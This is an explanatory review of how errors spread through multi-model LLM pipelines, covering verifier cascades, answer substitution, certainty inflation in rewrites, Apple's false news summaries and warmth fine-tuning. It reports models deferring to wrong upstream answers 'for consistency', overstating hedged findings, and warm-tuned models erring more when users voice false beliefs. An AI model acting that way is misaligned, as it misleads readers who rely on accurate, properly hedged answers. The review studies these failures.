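*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case. Let α be the chance that a particular error gets past one check. If α varies from error to error, the share that gets past k checks is the average of αᵏ, which is higher than the kth power of the average α. In an extreme case, a quarter of the errors always escape and the rest never do. Three checks then let through 25%, the same as one check, whereas the formula for independent checks gives 0.25³, or 1.6%. The figures for the financial chain, 24.6% after one check and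 23.1% after three, are close to this extreme.

Even a moderate overlap makes a large difference. Han takes a check that catches 70% of errors and assumes a correlation of 0.3 between its verdicts on the same error. If half the answers are initially wrong, the formula for independent checks predicts that 0.24% of those that pass five checks are wrong. Accounting for the correlation raises this to 4.7%, about 20 times as many. Each check removes the errors it recognises easily, so the remaining errors are harder for later checks of the same kind to catch.

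The recommended remedy is to make the checks less alike, for example by using another model family or another source of evidence. This favors chains of different models, but even models from different developers can share more misses than chance would predict. In the second experiment, DeepSeek's model missed 84 of the planted errors and Qwen3.5 missed 45. Both missed the same 25 errors, compared with about 11 expected if their misses were independent. A second judge still helped, since the pair found 92.8% of the errors and Qwen3.5 alone found 87.0%.

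*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a similar benefit when models reviewed code and documents with planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The reviewers also differed in ability, so some of the gain may come from having a stronger reviewer, not just a different one.

Tests with planted errors may make these judges look better than they are. A script changes numbers without regard to which errors a model would accept, whereas a model can make mistakes that it also accepts on review. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Han therefore recommends measuring checks on the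 mistakes that the chain's own models make. Planted errors are a particularly poor substitute for those mistakes when one model fills every role in the chain, including judge.

### The evidence for the first handoff

The escape rates have another flaw, which matters for deciding where to put a check. Singh and Pawar calculate every rate as a share of the original 346 errors. Most of those errors were no longer in the text by the third check, but the calculation still counts each missing error as an escape. Dividing by the errors still present gives different rates.

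| Check after | Errors still in the text | Errors flagged | Share of those present that the check flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43.5% |

The second check was almost as effective as the first on the errors it could have found. The third was weaker, but it flagged 43.5% of the errors that were left, not a tenth. That rate still doesn't show what to expect from a single check placed late in an otherwise unchecked chain, because the earlier checks had already removed many of the easier errors. The paper nevertheless uses the 89.3% escape rate to explain why a final check fails, and calls the third handoff check "economically unjustified" where resources are tight.

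The table also shows that although the first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, 70.2% were still in the text that the analyst stage produced, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. The steepest fall came one stage later, to 24.6% with checks and 65.9% without.

Two explanations are plausible. The analyst stage may have failed to apply many of the correction notes, so that the second check had to repeat them before the writer stage applied them. Nearly all of the second check's flags did concern errors that the first had already flagged. Alternatively, the analyst stage may have quoted the wrong figure next to the right one, and the writer stage may then have kept only the right one. The second check was responsible for much of the correction if the analyst stage failed to apply the notes, whereas the first check was responsible for most of it if the analyst stage quoted both figures.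 The experiment did not include a run with only the first check, which would have settled this, so the claim that the first check is worth more than the other two combined remains untested.

The design also favoured the first check because every error was already in the text when it ran. In real chains, later stages add errors too, as the charity's stylizer did by dropping "may", and an earlier check cannot catch them. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) includes this limit in its model.

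Checking figures at the first handoff is still sensible because it takes little work, the figures are closest to their form in the source, and no later conclusions depend on them yet. But the operator should also test whether the next stage's output reflects the correction, which a program can do by searching that output for the rejected figure.

How often a stage follows a correction probably depends on the model, and the models in these experiments are old. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in January 2027, and since September 2026 Google has offered the Gemini 2.5 models only to existing users. Each run also used the same model in all four roles. A newer or different model as the analyst might have followed more of the notes, or questioned a cost of $71.2 billion before any check flagged it.

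## Does a later model correct an earlier one?

The later stages of the financial chain had no access to the filing, so the experiment could not show whether a model with the evidence would have flagged a wrong figure. Two other experiments from 2026 come closer to answering this, though their results at first seem to conflict. In one, models that had the right evidence gave up correct answers after reading another model's wrong one. In the other, a text contained fewer unsupported claims after two more models rewrote it.

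*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates three things a later model can do: pass on an error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) points out that different mixtures of adopted and corrected errors can produce the same final result. An experiment therefore has to compare what the later model writes with and without the earlier model's text.

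### A receiver that has its own evidence

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a two-stage chain. The first model answered a question and passed on its answer and reasoning. The second model, the receiver, got this message and everything it needed to answer the question itself, such as the relevant passages or the structure of a database. In the control condition, the receiver got the same prompt with the message left blank.

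The questions came from five benchmarks. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require a model to combine facts from several passages, DROP tests reading comprehension, and BIRD tests whether a model can write database queries. GPT-4o mini wrote the messages in the main runs. The five receivers were GPT-4o mini and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, so most pairs combined two different models.

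The researchers counted a question as one a receiver could answer alone if the receiver got it right in at least two of three runs with the evidence but no message. This gave 2,667 cases across all receivers and benchmarks. With the message in the prompt, the receivers got 297 of them wrong, or 11.1%. This loss rate was highest for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, at 32%, and lowest for GPT-4o mini on 2WikiMultihopQA, at 1.5%.

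These rates include questions where the message was right and could do little harm. Losses were much heavier when the message was wrong. On the BIRD questions with a wrong message, GPT-4o mini answered 17 correctly without the message, but got 11 of those wrong when it was given the message.

The messages also corrected answers that the receivers got wrong on their own. Adding up the counts for every benchmark except DROP gives both effects for each receiver.

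| Receiver | Wrong alone, right with the message | Right alone, wrong with the message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74 of 269 | 43 of 361 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72 of 242 | 50 of 388 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27 of 175 | 76 of 455 |
| GLM-5 | 12 of 147 | 54 of 483 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 17 of 133 | 51 of 497 |

The two receivers that did worst alone gained more correct answers than they lost. The three stronger receivers gained 56 and lost 181, because GPT-4o mini's messages could help them little and they had many correct answers to lose. A builder who puts a cheap drafter before an expensive reviewer should therefore also test the reviewer without the draft. When three other models wrote messages for GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, its average accuracy rose in all six combinations, although two of the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

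A wrong message can still contain useful reasoning. On 22 MuSiQue questions, GPT-4o mini did better with a wrong message from Kimi K2.6 than with no message, and for 86% of those questions the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning.

### Answer substitution

Gong and colleagues use the term "answer substitution" for the harmful pattern, in which a receiver that can answer correctly from its evidence reads a wrong message and gives that message's answer instead. They examined 82 losses and found that the receiver had copied the message's answer in 77 (94%). If the messages had merely confused the receiver, its mistakes would have varied more. Even with only five plausible wrong answers per question, chance would produce a match about 20% of the time.

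The researchers also had another model rewrite the messages to reach the opposite conclusion, while keeping the receiver's evidence the same. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o mini's answers followed the message in both directions. When the original message was correct, the model scored 90.8% without it, 96.0% with it and 57.0% with the reversed version. When the original message was wrong, the model scored 57.4% without it, 37.0% with it and 66.7% with the corrected version.

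When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 usually cited relevant evidence before giving the wrong answer. One question asked whether the film director Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the message "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then adopted that answer "for consistency". Another question asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. Without the message, DeepSeek found two dates, in 2005 and 2010, and chose the later one. When the message named the 2005 date, DeepSeek quoted only that match. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the first example at least shows that DeepSeek had found the evidence.

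Unused evidence is common in longer agent runs too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. 90% of those runs contained evidence against the error, but the system never used it.

Step-by-step reasoning helped mainly against errors the researchers had inserted. On HotpotQA, it cut the share of correct answers that DeepSeek lost to inserted errors from 45% to 9%, and the share that Kimi lost from 15% to 1%. It produced no significant improvement in any of the four models tested when the first model had made the mistake naturally. A natural mistake usually comes with reasoning that leads to it, which may make it more persuasive than an inserted one.

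On the BIRD benchmark, three receivers together lost one of 113 correct answers when the researchers changed only the conclusion of a correct message. When the messages contained natural mistakes, every receiver had a higher loss rate on BIRD than on the other four benchmarks. Like the judges in the financial experiment, receivers may therefore look better in tests with inserted errors than they are.

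### What protected the right answer

Gong and colleagues tested whether a receiver is less likely to accept a message if it comes from an unreliable source. They used HotpotQA questions that the receiver could answer alone and for which the message was wrong. The totals below combine GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6.

| Description of the message | Correct answers lost, out of 198 |
|---|---|
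| No message | 2 |
| Draft from a teammate | 30 |
| Draft from an unverified tool | 27 |
| No source given | 34 |
| Draft from a teammate, with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 27 |

The differences between the four descriptions are small enough to be due to chance. This sample could miss a modest benefit, but none of the descriptions had nearly as large an effect as leaving the message out. The BIRD prompt even included a warning to every receiver that the draft might be wrong and an instruction to correct it if needed.

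Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not help either, because it still switched to the wrong answer afterwards. But if the chain records the first answer, the operator can use any disagreement with the message to identify questions that need checking.

Among the versions the researchers compared, the largest gains came from telling the receiver that a particular answer in the message conflicted with a particular piece of evidence. A general warning helped less, and a warning about the wrong error did not help. Whoever writes a specific warning has to know the error already, so this method can deliver a correction but can't detect errors.

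Deleting a wrong message helped more when the receiver was also changed. On questions with a wrong message, deleting it and running GPT-4o mini again raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points on BIRD, 6.7 on MuSiQue and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Deleting it and using a different receiver raised accuracy by 21.7, 30.8 and 24.0 points, respectively.

Much of the extra gain came from the new receivers' greater ability. Among eight replacements on BIRD, accuracy without a message explained 77% of the variation in the gain. But ability was not the only factor, since GPT-4.1 mini was almost exactly as accurate alone as GPT-4o mini and still gained 17.4 points. This may be because GPT-4o mini had already got all of the questions wrong as the first stage. A second run of the same model therefore started at a disadvantage, while a different model might not make the same mistakes.

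### When to delete a message

An operator does not know in advance which messages are wrong and needs a detector to flag them. Deleting a wrong message raises accuracy by some amount g, while deleting a correct one lowers it by c. If a fraction q of the flagged messages really are wrong, deletion pays on average when

q·g > (1 − q)·c, or q > c / (c + g).

The fraction q is the detector's precision. On BIRD, deleting a wrong message gains 10.9 points and deleting a correct one loses 20.7, so the break-even precision is 20.7 / 31.6, or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain is only 1.7 points and the loss is 25.4, which raises the break-even precision to 94%.

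Gong and colleagues report these two thresholds, and the others in the table come from applying the same calculation to their other averages. The detector was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw both the message and the evidence.

| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that were wrong | 61.3% | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Break-even precision for deletion | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Break-even precision for deletion and a different receiver | 37% | 18% | 33% |
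| Detector's precision | 91.8% | 81.1% | 35.0% |
| Accuracy with every message | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy after deleting flagged messages | 46.0% | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy after also changing the receiver | 49.3% | 61.4% | 76.9% |

The results match the rule. Deletion alone raised accuracy on BIRD and MuSiQue, where the detector was precise enough, and lowered it slightly on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was not. With a different receiver, the thresholds are much lower, and accuracy rose on all three. But the changes on 2WikiMultihopQA are well within the margin of error.

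The detector's precision was low on 2WikiMultihopQA largely because few messages there were wrong. It flagged 7 of the 16 wrong messages and 13 of the 104 correct ones, so 13 of its 20 flags were false. Its false-alarm rate was not much higher than on BIRD, where it flagged 5 of 58 correct messages. Precision can fall for the same reason when a builder upgrades the first model. With fewer errors to find, a detector that was once precise enough to justify deletion may no longer be.

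The rule also holds only if flagged messages are typical. If the detector mostly finds obvious errors that the receiver would have rejected anyway, deleting them gains less than g. An operator can check this by running the receiver with and without a sample of flagged messages.

### Three models that rewrite one another

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers and found a more encouraging result. They ran 500 chains, half with two stages and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each later model received the original prompt and everything the earlier models had written, but no source documents.

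In the three-stage chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first stage to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers conclude that later models reduce hallucinations but lose some correct information.

The main runs cannot separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of changing models. Each model's averages exactly match those for one stage, which means that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Llama might write in a way that earns a lower score. The researchers also tested all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the two effects.

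| Last model | Final hallucination score in its two orders | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 scored 0.422 when it wrote first in the main runs and about 0.33 when it wrote last. This difference within one model is more than half of the original fall of 0.150, so the earlier drafts do seem to have helped. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy did not fall when it wrote last, so the loss of accuracy in the main runs may come from having Llama write last rather than from rewriting itself.

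Accuracy was higher with source documents than with extra models. In the paper's comparison, a single model scored 0.792 for accuracy without retrieved documents and 0.815 with them, while the three-stage chain scored 0.769. But the chain had the lowest hallucination score, so the choice between these methods depends heavily on what that score measures.

### Whether vaguer text lowers the score

To calculate the hallucination score, Jamshidi and colleagues split each response into single claims and estimate in two ways how likely each claim is to be a hallucination. One estimate comes from a language model acting as a judge. The other uses the formula

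[(1 − s) + λψ] / (1 + λ).

Here s is the claim's similarity in meaning to the nearest fact on a reference list, ψ is its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and λ is the weight given to that resemblance. The response's score is a weighted mixture of the two estimates, averaged over its claims.

A score of 0.272 does not mean that 27% of the claims are false, because even a claim identical to a reference fact scores above zero whenever λ is positive, since ψ never reaches zero. Similarity is also an imperfect test of truth. "A trial of 2,120 adults" is very similar to "a trial of 212 adults". A correct detail may also score badly if it is missing from the reference list.

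Vaguer text can therefore lower the score. Suppose a response makes five claims, four of which score 0.2 and one 0.9, for an average of 0.34. If the next model deletes the claim that scored 0.9, the average falls to 0.20, whether or not that claim was true. Replacing it with a general statement close to something on the list has a similar effect.

The researchers' own analysis of claims suggests this happened to some extent. Between one stage and the next, they classed 35.2% of claims as corrected, 19.4% as weakened and 11.4% as deleted. In another 3.8% of cases, a true claim became unsupported or disappeared. They acknowledge that later models may replace specific statements with "safer but less informative statements". Even the share of corrected claims is uncertain, because the researchers identified corrections partly by a fall in the same score. Counting the true claims in the first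 and last versions of each text would be a better test.

A score can also penalise a model for correcting an error openly. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three agents planned a trip, and one had instructions naming the wrong destination. If another agent reports that the booking is for the wrong city, its message repeats the false claim without endorsing it. The automatic judge counted such reports as hallucinations. By that measure, a chain that silently deletes errors scores better than one that explains its corrections.

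### How both results can be true

The models in the two experiments had different information. The receivers that Gong and colleagues tested had evidence that contained the answer, so a wrong message could make them miss a question they would otherwise have answered correctly. The models in the longer chains had only the original prompt, the earlier drafts and what they had learned in training, but the prompt still meant they could approach the topic afresh.

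A stage that sees only the previous stage's output has fewer chances to recover. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) reports that chains of this kind kept only 23–67% of their normal accuracy after a single fault at the first stage, depending on which of four small models they used. The financial chain had the same design, and Singh and Pawar found that its wrong figures also became harder to detect as later stages rewrote them.

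The tasks also differed. A receiver that must give one short answer can only keep the message's answer or replace it. Some of the prompts labeled that answer the "Initial Answer", which may have made the task look like finishing someone else's work. A model that rewrites several paragraphs can also soften or omit a doubtful claim without finding out whether it is true. The charity's stylizer could change "a trial of 2,120 adults" to "a large trial". This would remove the false number, but readers would still think a trial of 212 people was large.

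An average score can improve even when a model loses some correct answers. GPT-4o mini corrected 74 wrong answers with the help of messages but lost 43 correct ones. For a charity that publishes medical news, those losses may matter more than the higher average.

Both experiments omit parts of an ordinary writing chain. Gong and colleagues always supplied the right evidence and used questions with definite answers, while Jamshidi and colleagues supplied no documents. None of the models tested is among the strongest now available, and newer ones may keep correct answers more often. Kimi K2.6 lost only three of 70 correct answers on HotpotQA when the message came from a teammate, but its losses on BIRD were much higher, so this resistance depended on the task.

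### Inherited and fresh errors

An error in a later stage's output may come from an earlier stage or from the later stage itself. Barrak attributed the vast majority of lasting failures in his chains to a flawed plan in the first step. He based this on how often the planners were wrong, which does not show how many failures a correct plan would have prevented.

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared a later stage's error rates with and without earlier faults. It used a chain of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to turn peer reviews of 3,900 scientific papers into a benchmark. One stage sorted the reviewers' comments into categories, and a later stage decided who was right when a paper's authors disputed a comment. Doctoral students then checked the results for 50 papers.

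The later stage's error rate, weighted by comment length, was 31.41% when the earlier work was sound and 47.45% when it was faulty. Faulty inputs made errors more likely, but they accounted for about 11% of the text, so only 15.73% of the later errors, by length, followed an earlier fault.

Even that figure overstates what better sorting would achieve, because the later stage would have got some of those disputes wrong anyway. If a fraction u of the inputs is faulty, and the error rates with sound and faulty inputs are e₀ and e₁, the share of errors that sound inputs would prevent is

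u(e₁ − e₀) / [(1 − u)e₀ + u·e₁].

With u = 0.11, this comes to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the comments with faulty inputs were otherwise no harder to judge. If ambiguous comments tended to confuse both stages, the true share is lower. For disputes between two reviewers, 3.17% of the later errors followed an earlier fault, but only two entries had faulty inputs, which is too few for a useful comparison.

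Judging these disputes was hard for people too. The students agreed with the chain on about 80% of the disputes over accepted papers but only 50% of those over rejected ones, where the final decision often didn't address the point in dispute. So some of the later stage's errors may be disagreements about unclear cases.

On HotpotQA, by contrast, GPT-4o mini made roughly 67 errors on 200 questions with the messages in the prompt, and about 63 of them followed a wrong message. Someone who only matched faulty inputs to faulty outputs in a log would blame the first stage for 94% of the errors. But without the messages, GPT-4o mini still made about 43 errors on the questions whose messages were wrong, so the wrong messages account for about 20 of the 67 errors, or 30%.

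This is still much more than 5%, probably because both stages were answering the same question. In the peer-review chain, the later stage had to make a new and difficult judgement, and the comment's category mattered less to that judgement. A builder can find out which situation applies by running the later stage on inputs known to be correct. If it still makes many errors, improving the earlier stage will not help much.

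A model can still make later errors after an early one is corrected. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The questions were obscure, such as who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and had the same model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

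Later errors fell about as much when the researchers inserted a different wrong fact as when they inserted the correct one, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems that the later errors had depended on the first. Among the 97 answers in which the model continued after both changes, 45.4% had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked directly, the models answered only two of the 111 questions correctly, so they had little information about these subjects to use, even when given the correct name.

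Some of the fall probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. They selected responses that had already elaborated on an error, and a new continuation would not necessarily do the same. The experiment also had one model continue its own text rather than testing a chain of different models. Even so, nearly half of the continuations from a correct fact contained another false or unsupported claim. If a handoff check corrects a wrong name, the operator still needs to check whatever the next model adds about that person.

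## The rewriting stage: how a change of style changes a claim

A stage can introduce a falsehood even when its only task is to change the wording. In the charity's newsletter, the stylizer dropped "may" and turned a possible effect into an established one. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75.3% of the rewrites expressed more or less certainty than the original.

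### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model turns an original text x₀ into a new version x₁, the change in certainty is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. A positive δ means the new version sounds more certain, which makes it a falsehood if the original was as confident as the evidence allowed. A negative δ is usually less harmful, though it can make a well-supported result look doubtful. The measure doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so a false sentence rewritten with the same certainty has a δ of zero.

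The difficulty is estimating c(x). Older classifiers score one sentence at a time and barely distinguish between sentences that score near the top of the scale. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something, and 0.999 after the researchers changed the verb to "strongly support".

Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side. They did not tell the judge which text was the original. It reasoned about the wording of both and picked one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeated the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

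To validate the judge, 129 people each compared 20 pairs of texts from a set of 240. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical participant's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts how a group of readers would react better than a typical reader does, but people could reasonably dispute many of its individual verdicts.

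The judge also raises some false alarms. In an earlier test with a simpler prompt, it compared 100 pairs meant to express equal certainty and found an increase in nine and a decrease in four. The study's lowest distortion rate, 12.5%, could therefore be mostly noise, but false alarms on that scale cannot explain rates of 40% or more.

### Distortion by task and direction

The scientific sentences were 397 findings from published papers. Each model paraphrased them and also rewrote them in the style of a New York Times journalist. The medical sentences were 800 observations from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased these and also rewrote them in plain language.

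| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

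News style caused the most distortion in every model. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", which present a result as settled. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept "We find" and the original verbs. Some of this distortion may be normal in science journalism, but the judge found a change in only 23.9% of real news sentences about the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had different aims and more than one sentence of context.

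Some of the changes did more than remove a hedge. One paper reported what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first convincing evidence that a professional group was more accurate than others at matching faces. A model's version contained the phrases "a notable breakthrough" and "unparalleled precision". In an X-ray report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size."

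Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced. On the medical sentences, only Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it. These averages understate the risk to cautious claims like the charity's "may reduce relapse", because sentences that are already confident have little room to become more confident. Among the most hedged quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50–75% of cases.

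When models paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts, they changed a smaller share of the claims, between 15.0% and 24.8%. Increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one in every model. Even at the lowest rate, a text with ten claims would contain an average of 1.5 altered ones. The researchers treat these figures as preliminary because they did not validate this version of the judge against human readers.

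It is unclear why the models do this. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the claims models strengthen and the claims they endorse when asked directly. Length did not fully explain the effect either, though shorter sentences have less room for hedges. Randomness is not the cause. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, increased distortion by 9–20%, mostly through greater certainty. A builder who uses that setting to make a stylizer more predictable may therefore get more overstatement.

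### Repeated rewriting and larger models

A chain may rewrite the same sentence more than once, for instance to shorten it and then fit it to a house style. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. On the medical sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of cases after one pass and in 40% after five. The share of cases where it had lowered certainty barely changed. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first pass.

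If every pass had inflated a fresh 20% of the sentences that were still intact, the total after five passes would have been

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The actual figure of 40% suggests that the risk was uneven, with the most fragile hedges lost early and the remaining sentences harder to overstate. A chain of different models could do worse, but the experiment didn't test one. The medical sentences also had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 expressions of uncertainty or the like per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences.

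Larger models gave mixed results. For news rewriting, subtracting the increases from the total shows what happened in each direction.

| Model | Any change | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
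| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

GPT-5.4 overstated fewer findings than the much smaller nano model but understated more, and its total is slightly higher. For a publisher worried mainly about overstatement, that is still an improvement. Claude Opus 4.7 also overstated far fewer findings than Haiku, while the larger Gemini model did not improve on the smaller one. On medical paraphrases, larger models were not consistently better.

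The choice of developer seems to matter more than model size. However, the judge was a GPT-5.4 model, and it may be less sensitive to changes in certainty when a closely related model did the rewriting. The researchers confirmed the ranking of the three GPT models with an older classifier, but that does not settle whether the judge favours GPT models over Claude and Gemini.

### Asking for the same certainty

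The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the stylizer's prompt. Belem and colleagues added three, one after another, telling the models to preserve the meaning, then also not to hallucinate, and finally also to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion on the scientific sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

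The instruction about certainty also removed the bias towards overstatement, which the general instructions to preserve meaning and avoid hallucination had not done. Rewrites now increased certainty about as often as they decreased it, or slightly less often, so roughly 20% still overstated the finding. A publisher that measured only the average change in certainty across its articles might conclude that the new prompt had solved the problem, because overstatements and understatements would cancel out in the average. But about 40% of the sentences would still differ in certainty from their sources.

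The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change its certainty. They did not test this, but the judge they built for the study could make the comparison.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

Soon after Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the UK in December 2024, a model on readers' iPhones turned accurate news into a false headline. It condensed several BBC News notifications into one, which appeared under the BBC News name and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The rest of the notification summarised two other stories accurately, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

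The same article describes an error closer to the laboratory results. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The summary presented a possible arrest as one that had happened. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the summary. A check for shared words alone could easily miss this error, because "Netanyahu" and "arrest" both appear in a correct account. Apple's task was also harder than changing a sentence's style, since the model had to fit several unrelated stories into a line or two.

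The BBC could not catch the error before readers saw it, even if its journalists checked every headline, because Apple's model rewrote the headlines on the reader's phone after the BBC had sent them. TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable* (2025) pointed out that apps, including the BBC's, could not opt out of having their notifications summarised. A small icon marked the summaries, but Daring Fireball (2025) argued that even users who had knowingly switched the feature on could reasonably mistake a summary labelled "BBC News" for the BBC's own reporting.

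The BBC complained to Apple, and a BBC spokesperson said that audiences must be able to trust "any information or journalism published in our name", including notifications. Apple declined to comment at the time. More errors followed in January, including one that named the darts player Luke Littler as a champion before he had played the final. MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) quotes a BBC spokesperson demanding that Apple fix the problem urgently. In its first public response, reported in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025), Apple promised an update to make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text and encouraged users to report unexpected summaries.

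A clearer label would have shown readers who wrote the false headline, but the headline would still have been false. Later that month Apple went further and switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple said it was working on improvements, and that the BBC was pleased the company had listened. Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

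Apple brought back news summaries without waiting for that, in a July 2025 test version of iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* describes a red-text warning on the settings screen that summarization might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information. Apple kept the feature in the finished release and labelled the summaries as its own, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*.

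The warning makes readers responsible for checking the summary. They can do this by opening the article, but the summary is meant to save them from having to, and a plausible false headline gives them no particular reason to look. Apple's software is better placed to check because it has the original notification when it writes the summary.

Later tests found a related fault in the same feature. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* gave Apple's model 70,000 messages about people at work, each with an ambiguous pronoun. In 77% of the summaries, the model tied the pronoun to a particular profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 other ambiguous situations, it invented an association 15% of the time. A smaller Google model did so 6% of the time, so small size alone does not explain the fault. These rates do not apply to ordinary notifications, because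 the tests used deliberately ambiguous messages and developer tools, as AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases if the query is vague* notes. The tests date from February 2026 and so predate the new generation of Apple Intelligence, which Apple released that September, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026).

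### The dispute over training for warmth

A builder can train a model to adopt a tone instead of describing the tone in the prompt. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of that tone. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning for a warm, empathetic tone also makes a model less accurate.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the result and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their headline finding is that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models', but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The increase was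 larger when users sounded sad (11.9 points) or stated a false belief along with the question (11 points).

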